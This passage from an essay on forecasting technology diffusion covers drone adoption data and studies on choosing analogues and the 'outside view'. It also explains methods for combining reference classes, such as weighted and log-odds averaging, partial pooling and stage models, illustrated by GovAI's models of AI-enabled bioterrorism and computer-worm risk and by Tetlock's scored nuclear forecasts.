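A later dataset counts individual drones. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) reports that African states bought 905 from 1980 to 2019 and 1,054 since then, so they did start buying drones faster. But the two biggest years were 2022, with 247, and 2020, with 237, and the other years since 2020 average about 130. A chart that stopped in 2022 would end at the peak, making purchases look as if they were still climbing. The later figures may be too low, because some recent purchases may not be public yet.

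Buying can also be slow. Drone Wars UK's *States close to acquiring MALE armed drones* (2025) lists Canada, which signed a contract in December 2023 for delivery in 2028, and India, which signed in 2024 for delivery in 2029. Dating adoption by the contract rather than the delivery puts it four or five years earlier for these two countries. In a count of operators made today, both are censored cases because their drones have not yet been delivered.

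Small drones have spread in another way. Ukrainian soldiers began improvising weapons from first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, because Western arms were arriving too slowly. Goxho (2026) reported in April that Ukraine expected to produce seven million drones that year, and that drones were causing around three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties. A list of states with large armed drones omits these weapons. "Drones" is too broad a reference class for most forecasts, since it includes both an aircraft that takes five years to deliver and a device that soldiers can assemble themselves.

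### Tests of choosing analogues

Researchers have tested whether people choose analogues well, although mostly in fields far from weapons. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts using their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was and noted how it had ended. An administrator then turned their answers into forecasts, 46% of which were right.

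The figure rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogues and had direct experience of the closest one. This may be because experience helps people choose analogues, or because those experts knew more about such conflicts anyway. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, a popular account, gives this best subgroup's 60% as the accuracy of structured analogies in general. The 46% is the fairer figure, and it measures accuracy in predicting what people decided, not how long anything took.

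Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, ran a test closer to the question of how fast technologies spread. They took 21 electronic products launched in the United States after 1995, such as digital cameras and smartphones, and forecast each one's sales using a pool of 23 older products. To find the most similar older product, they compared 13 features, including portability, price relative to wages and whether the main use was entertainment. They then fitted the Bass model to the older product's sales and applied the resulting curve to the new one. The table gives the average error as a percentage of a product's mean yearly sales.

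| Basis of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| The best single analogue, identified with hindsight | 30% |
| The most similar analogue | 65% |
| One analogue chosen at random | 69% |
| The five most similar analogues, averaged | 53% |
| All 23 analogues, averaged | 53% |

Choosing the most similar product was not significantly better than choosing one at random. With only 21 products, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it would have detected a large one. A much better analogue was usually available, but matching on 13 sensible features failed to find it. Averaging analogues helped more than matching, and most of the gain came from the first five or six.

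These errors are probably lower than a real forecaster's would be. Goodwin and colleagues estimated each new product's eventual market from its actual sales, which nobody could have known at launch, and gave that estimate to every method. A real forecaster would have to estimate the market without those sales, which would be one of the hardest parts of the forecast.

Forecasts based on the older products would also have underestimated how fast the new ones spread. Goodwin and colleagues fitted an equation for q, the influence of earlier buyers in the Bass model, that allows for the length of each sales record. For a product with ten years of data, it gives a q of about 0.36 for launches before 1996 and 0.65 for later ones. A forecaster in 1995 could not have known about this increase, and choosing the closest match among older products would not have revealed it. Any forecast based on old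 cases could be wrong for the same reason, though for nuclear weapons the old cases would have led forecasters to overestimate the speed of spread.

In a later review, *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) describe how people go wrong when they pick analogues by judgement. People favour cases that are recent, easy to remember or only superficially similar. The first candidate tends to keep its influence even after someone suggests a better one. The choice is also subject to survivor bias, because only successful products have sales records long enough to use. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that for a radically new product, the chance of finding a good analogue may be so low that forecasters shouldn't use the method. They still argue that formal models, rather than intuition, should be at the centre of such forecasts.

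### The argument over the "outside view"

Forecasters often call reasoning from past cases the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case at hand the inside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about forecasting AI, came to think these terms did more harm than good. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he listed the things he had heard people call the outside view, including reference class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

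Kokotajlo objects that people use weaker methods while claiming the reputation of the stronger one. Researchers have tested forecasts based on many similar cases, but those tests give no support to someone who says "on the outside view, that seems unlikely" and means only that it sounds strange. Kokotajlo also separates reference classes from analogies, which are held to a lower standard and can rest on a few loosely similar cases. By this test, Flyvbjerg's 172 road projects are a reference class, and "AI will spread like the bomb" is an analogy. Kokotajlo wanted people to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they had used.

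One reviewer of the post replied that people misuse many good words, including "truth", and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own predictions. The reviewer preferred asking people what they mean to banning the phrase. Another reader thought the lists did have something in common, since one side concerns patterns and the other mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. For a forecast of spread, he seems right on the practical point, because nobody can check an "outside view" estimate of two years until the speaker names the cases and dates behind it.

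Another defence of reference classes is that even a poor one can beat intuition. Green and Armstrong's experts forecast better with a few imperfect analogues than with none. Nuclear forecasts from the 1960s also support this defence. In March 1963 there were four nuclear states, three of which had joined in the 18 years since the first. Extending that rate to the end of 1979 gives about seven, which is close to the true number and far below Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25. In 1965 there were five, and the same method would have predicted about 11 by 1995, much nearer the actual eight than Leonard Beaton's forecast of 32.

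The rule uses almost no information and ignores all differences among the candidates. It did well partly because the public forecasts were so bad, and some of those may have been meant more as warnings than as predictions. It also does worse over longer periods, because the rate didn't stay constant. Applied at the end of 1979, it would have predicted about 15 nuclear states by 2026, five more than have ever built the bomb.

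## Combining several analogues into one forecast

A forecaster who can't decide between several reference classes can estimate a probability from each and combine them, giving more weight to the classes that seem more relevant. The forecast still depends on judgement, but other people can see each judgement and replace it with their own.

### A procedure

1. Fix the start event, the end event and the denominator, and keep them the same for every class as far as the records allow.
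2. List the candidate classes, with a reason for each, before looking up how fast any of them spread. This is the main protection against cherry-picking.
3. Turn each class into a probability that the end event will happen by a set date.
4. Give each class a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Multiply each probability by its weight and add the results.
6. Repeat the sum with other weights that a reasonable person might choose.
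7. Write down the forecast, the classes, the weights and the source that will settle what happened.

Turning a class into a probability is easiest when the records give a delay for each case. The forecaster corrects for truncation if necessary, then counts the share of all cases that spread within the chosen period. If the records give only a yearly rate r, the chance over T years is:

1 − (1 − r)^T

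The lower rate for later nuclear projects, 3% a year, gives a 6% chance over two years. If there is nothing better, a median time can be used to estimate the chance. Laboratory techniques took a median of 13 years to become usable by people with little skill, which implies a 10% chance within two years if the chance is the same every year. That is probably too high, since even CRISPR took four years.

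### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory has demonstrated a new dual-use tool, and a government wants to know the chance that an outside group will be able to use it competently within two years. The forecaster lists three classes. State weapons projects give 5%, laboratory techniques give 10%, and software that people can copy gives 80%. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the forecast is:

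0.3 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 36.5%

A colleague who doubts that the tool's code will ever get out uses weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and gets 21%. Moving 0.1 of weight from weapons projects to software raises the forecast by 7.5 percentage points, so most of the disagreement is about the software class.

Each class's weight is the forecaster's probability that the tool will spread as that class did, so it should depend on how people would copy the tool rather than on general similarity. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point and give 31.7% here, but they overcount overlapping classes. Adding mobile apps as a fourth class, also at 80%, would raise the forecast to 44% without any new evidence.

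### What the average hides

None of the three classes gives a figure near the 36.5% average. The government should treat this forecast differently from one in which all three classes gave 36.5%, because in that case more research on which class applies would not change the forecast. Here, finding out that the laboratory plans to publish its code could move the forecast most of the way to 80%, and finding out that the tool needs a rare material could move it below 10%. The forecaster should therefore report the 5%, 10% and 80% along with the average.

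Keeping the classes separate, rather than recording only their average, also lets a forecaster reweight them as time passes. Suppose that after a year nobody outside the laboratory can use the tool. If each class's chance of spread is constant over time, the probability of a year without spread was 45% under the software class, compared with 95% and 97% under the others. The weight on software then falls from 0.40 to 0.24, and the forecast for the next two years falls from 36.5% to about 25%.

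### Averaging log-odds

Some forecasters average log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit in magnitude as p approaches 0 or 1. They convert each probability to log-odds, take the weighted average and convert the result back to a probability.

| Weights (weapons, techniques, software) | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
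|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Equal | 31.7% | 22.2% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 21.0% | 12.7% |

The log-odds figures are lower because this method is much more sensitive to the difference between 5% and 1%. If weapons projects gave 0.01% instead of 5%, the average of the probabilities in the first row would barely move, from 36.5% to 35%, but the log-odds figure would drop from 27% to 5%. If one class gave exactly zero, the log-odds figure would be zero whatever the other classes gave.

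Averaging probabilities suits reference classes better than averaging log-odds. If exactly one of the classes describes how the tool will spread, and each weight is the chance that its class is the right one, then by the laws of probability, the forecast should be the weighted average of the classes' probabilities. The case for averaging log-odds is stronger when several people estimate the same probability and their estimates tend to be off by a factor rather than a fixed amount, as when one says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000. A forecaster could reasonably use both methods, averaging log-odds across the experts who estimate each class and then averaging probabilities across the classes.

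### Classes with few cases

The 80% for software would be less impressive if it came from only five cases. Partial pooling deals with this by pulling each class towards the overall mean, and it pulls hardest on the classes with the fewest cases:

pooled share = overall mean + n / (n + k) × (class share − overall mean)

Here n is the number of cases in the class, and a larger k moves the estimate closer to the overall mean. When n equals k, the class's own record and the overall mean get equal weight. The formula has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for a book's sales, with n / (n + k) in place of ρ.

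Suppose seven of the 45 cases in the invented classes spread within two years. The overall mean is then 15.6%. The table uses k = 5.

| Class | Cases | Spread within two years | Share | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons projects | 20 | 1 | 5% | 7% |
| Laboratory techniques | 20 | 2 | 10% | 11% |
| Software | 5 | 4 | 80% | 48% |

With the original weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the forecast drops from 36.5% to about 25%. The forecast depends heavily on k, which should reflect how much the classes truly differ. If m is the overall mean and s is the standard deviation of the true shares, a common choice is k = m(1 − m) / s² − 1. A k of 5 corresponds to an s of about 15 percentage points. Doubling s to 30 points cuts k to about 0.5 and raises the forecast to 34%. Shares of 5%, 10% and 80% suggest that the classes differ a lot, so a k of 5 probably pools too much.

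Pooling also assumes that the forecaster had no reason beforehand to expect one class to be faster than another. That is plausible for several kinds of gene editor, but not for bombs and software. It is better to pool within families of similar technologies and use weights to combine the families. If a forecaster has already given software a low weight because it has few cases, pooling it as well counts the same doubt twice.

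### Splitting spread into stages

The rival approach estimates each obstacle separately. An outside group needs the knowledge of how the technology works, the materials, the skill to make it work and, if the end event is harmful use, the intent. In another invented example, a group has a 90% chance of getting the knowledge. Given that, it has a 50% chance of getting the materials, then a 40% chance of acquiring the skill, and finally a 30% chance of wanting to do harm:

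0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 5.4%

Splitting a forecast into steps shows which obstacle matters most and what a policy could change. It can also reveal disagreements that a single number hides. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, describes two hypothetical forecasters who in 1997 both give an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. Once the regime had survived, the first forecaster should have gone up to 90% and the second only to 20%. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

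The most common mistake is to multiply the probabilities of each stage as if the stages were independent. Suppose half of all groups are strong, with an 80% chance of getting the materials and an 80% chance of acquiring the skill, and half are weak, with a 10% chance of each. The average chance is 45% at each stage, and multiplying the averages gives about 20%. But 32.5% of groups pass both stages, because the groups that get the materials are mostly the strong ones, which are also more likely to acquire the skill.

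Other mistakes push the answer down too. Each extra stage lowers the result, so a forecaster who divides the work into many stages can make almost anything look very unlikely. A single chain also leaves out other routes. A group that steals or buys a finished weapon, for example, may skip several stages. The 5.4% figure also covers only one group. If ten such groups exist and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43%.

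Errors can also multiply, making the product much too high or much too low. If each of the four estimates is 1.5 times too high, the product is about five times too high. Mixing reference classes avoids this, because the recorded delays already reflect every obstacle and every route that people found. But a mixture can't show what would happen if one obstacle disappeared, which is often what a government or an AI company wants to know.

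### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has estimated two risks from AI by breaking each into stages. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. Its model starts with the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money. It multiplies this by the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share who could overcome the practical obstacles outside it, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release would cause an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. It then multiplies the result by an estimate of deaths per epidemic to get expected deaths.

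No such attack has ever happened, so there is no reference class for the whole event. Righetti instead looked for a reference class for each stage of the attack. The table gives the figures for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering.

| Stage | Evidence | What it suggested | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the virus | Survey of experts and superforecasters | About 1% | 1% |
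| | Error rates in surgery and other technical work | About 0.02% | |
| Practical obstacles | Individuals who sought biological weapons | 21% obtained them | 26% |
| | Plots against US presidents | Above 6% | |
| | Major heists | Below 78% | |
| Trying in a given year | Comparable past plots | 0.01 per million people | 0.03 per million |
| | Plots against US presidents | 0.1 per million people | |
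| Causing an epidemic | Mostly expert interviews | – | 20% |

Righetti used diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships as a rough check on how long a lone attacker would persist. These classes have little to do with biology, and Righetti uses several of them only to set limits on the estimate. The limits for practical obstacles, 6% and 78%, are too far apart to narrow it much.

The choice of averaging method makes a large difference to the estimate of how many would try. The two classes differ tenfold, and 0.03 is close to their geometric mean, which is what averaging log-odds gives for very small probabilities. The plain average would be 0.055, nearly twice as high. Righetti describes the choice of 0.03 as a judgement and gives no formula.

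Righetti also recognised that success at one stage is linked to success at the others. Someone able enough to make a virus is probably better than average at everything else, so their success rate for practical obstacles should be higher than the general population's. Righetti raises this rate from about 20% to 50% in the text for this reason, but uses 26% in the main tables and 33% in the summary. Using 50% instead of 26% would almost double the estimated number of science graduates capable of an attack.

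In the model, the chance of an epidemic from such an attack is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus and helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the chance rises to 1.05% a year, with a range of 0.15% to 12.75%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

Part of that increase comes from more attempts rather than greater ability, because Righetti assumes that people without a doctorate would be twice as likely to try if success became easier. Multiplying the central values gives about 1.1% a year with this assumption and 0.7% without it, so it accounts for nearly half of the increase. A laboratory trial can measure ability but not how many people would want to attack. The trial with novices gave no sign that AI models from mid-2025 had reached Righetti's scenario.

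Righetti's sensitivity tests also show how the stages interact. If Righetti raises only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share who would make an attempt rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, they exceed 100,000 a year.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year at present and 0.6% in the AI scenario, fairly close to Righetti's. But they had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, which may have anchored them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent forecasts would be.

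A median could also mislead for one question in an earlier, larger survey. When asked whether a design for a virus capable of causing an epidemic already exists, one cluster of respondents gave low probabilities and another gave high ones. Righetti gave this result little weight, partly because some respondents seemed to have misread the question. If the split was real, a middle value describes almost nobody's view, just as 36.5% describes none of the three invented classes.

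### GovAI's model of computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses a more direct reference class, worms (programs that spread between computers by themselves) that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, have done at least $1 billion of damage since 2009, which gives a rate of about 13% a year.

Both attacks came in 2017, within about two months of the leak of EternalBlue and other American exploits. If we count the leak as one event that caused both, the rate is about 6%.

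Of the 17 major worms on the best available list, 13 date from 1999 to 2004. Halstead and Righetti use this list but have reservations about its damage figures. Hackers with modest skills launched many of these worms, until better email filters and faster patching made that much harder. The years since 2009 are the better reference class if powerful exploits stay scarce, but if AI makes them common, the early 2000s may be a better guide to how many people would use them.

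The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance of being able to launch a worm by the chance that at least one member would want to. The result, p, is the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of an attack from at least one class is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. This formula assumes that the classes act independently, but a leak can equip several at once. For two classes with a 20% chance each, the total is 36% if they are independent and 20% if they always act together.

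Halstead and Righetti concede that they should probably have estimated the number of attackers separately. Their survey suggested that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professional hackers. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing, the chance of at least one willing hacker would be 63% at the lower number and practically certain at the higher. Two respondents who agreed about what hackers are like could therefore give different answers because they assumed different numbers of hackers.

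The model is deliberately small. Splitting a problem into parts can improve estimates, but when data are sparse, simple models usually do as well as complex ones or better. A model with more parts also requires its builder to make more choices that others can't easily check.

To test the model, they also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the overall risk directly, without showing them the authors' estimates. In the scenario, AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop top-grade exploits within three months, using freely downloadable models without safeguards. The median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, about 3.5 times the figure without such AI. The median superforecaster gave 15%, three times the figure without it.

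The wording of the question made a larger difference. Halstead and Righetti used respondents' estimates of how likely a $10 billion worm was without the new AI to calculate expected damage, which came to $2.4 billion a year for experts and $1 billion for superforecasters. When asked about total damage from all such worms, the same groups gave about $15 billion and $10 billion. Smaller attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, because the largest worms should do most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti found the higher figures implausible, since the historical record suggests about $1 billion a year.

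Tiny probabilities may explain some of it. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion a year to the expected total. By comparison, changing the type of probability distribution in the model usually moved the median by less than 20%. The medians could also change if a few people changed their minds, since there were 21 respondents in the first round and 17 in the second.

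The superforecasters surveyed expected AI to reach the scenario's threshold in 2029, and the experts expected it in 2031. Most gave their forecasts in 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. An open-weight model has since matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, although that doesn't test how many moderately skilled hackers could write such exploits.

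### Specialists and base rates over 25 years

Few forecasts of this kind have been public for long enough to score, but Tetlock and colleagues scored some that were. They had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Fifteen of the 47 counted as specialists on nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

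The researchers used the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. These are the averages for the 25-year forecasts:

| Forecast | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The base rate for every case | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| No change anywhere | 0.12 | 0.23 |

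On nuclear weapons, specialists beat both generalists and the base rate, even though the base rate was calculated with hindsight. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened and 9% to changes that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, though both groups beat the base rate. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists may have had an advantage only on nuclear weapons because the engineering behind a bomb is better understood than the politics behind a new border.

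The nuclear result depends on just three events: the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006. By the usual dates, India and Pakistan already had the bomb before the first survey, so the specialists were predicting when those two would reveal it, and only North Korea was a new nuclear power. The main significance test compares 126 sets of forecasts, but the same country can appear in six of them, so the test overstates the strength of the evidence. But specialists kept their lead when the researchers counted only the three actual events as hard questions, and when they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb.

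The researchers asked about 21 candidates in each survey, all states except one entry covering terrorist groups. They counted five changes in 42 questions, or 12% over 25 years, with Pakistan and North Korea counted once for each survey. Including every country would have added many easy questions about places like Iceland and made the base rate far lower.

Most forecasters also underestimated how risk builds up over time. Someone who gives a 10% chance for five years should give 41% for 25 years if the risk stays constant. Most people who started at 10% or more gave lower long-range figures than a constant risk implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest. A forecaster who combines reference classes can avoid this error by calculating the probabilities for longer periods instead of guessing them.

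In both subjects, the average of enough people's forecasts beat both the typical individual and the base rate, with most of the gain coming from the first few people added. A more elaborate method, which estimates how much separate information each person has, did best over 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly better over 25 years. The elaborate method started from the true base rates, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997, so its lead over the shorter periods may be overstated.

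Scoring a single forecast reveals little, because either forecaster could do better by luck. In the invented example, if the tool spreads within two years, the 36.5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.40 and the 21% forecast gets 0.62. If it doesn't spread, they get 0.13 and 0.04. For rare disasters, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. The logarithmic penalty for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens is severe, whereas a Brier score can't exceed 1.

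A government that makes many such forecasts can learn more by scoring the forecasts from each class as well as the combined average. If the software class gave a probability of about 80% in each of 20 forecasts, but only five of those technologies spread within the forecast period, the forecasters have a reason to give that class less weight, whatever they think of the analogy.
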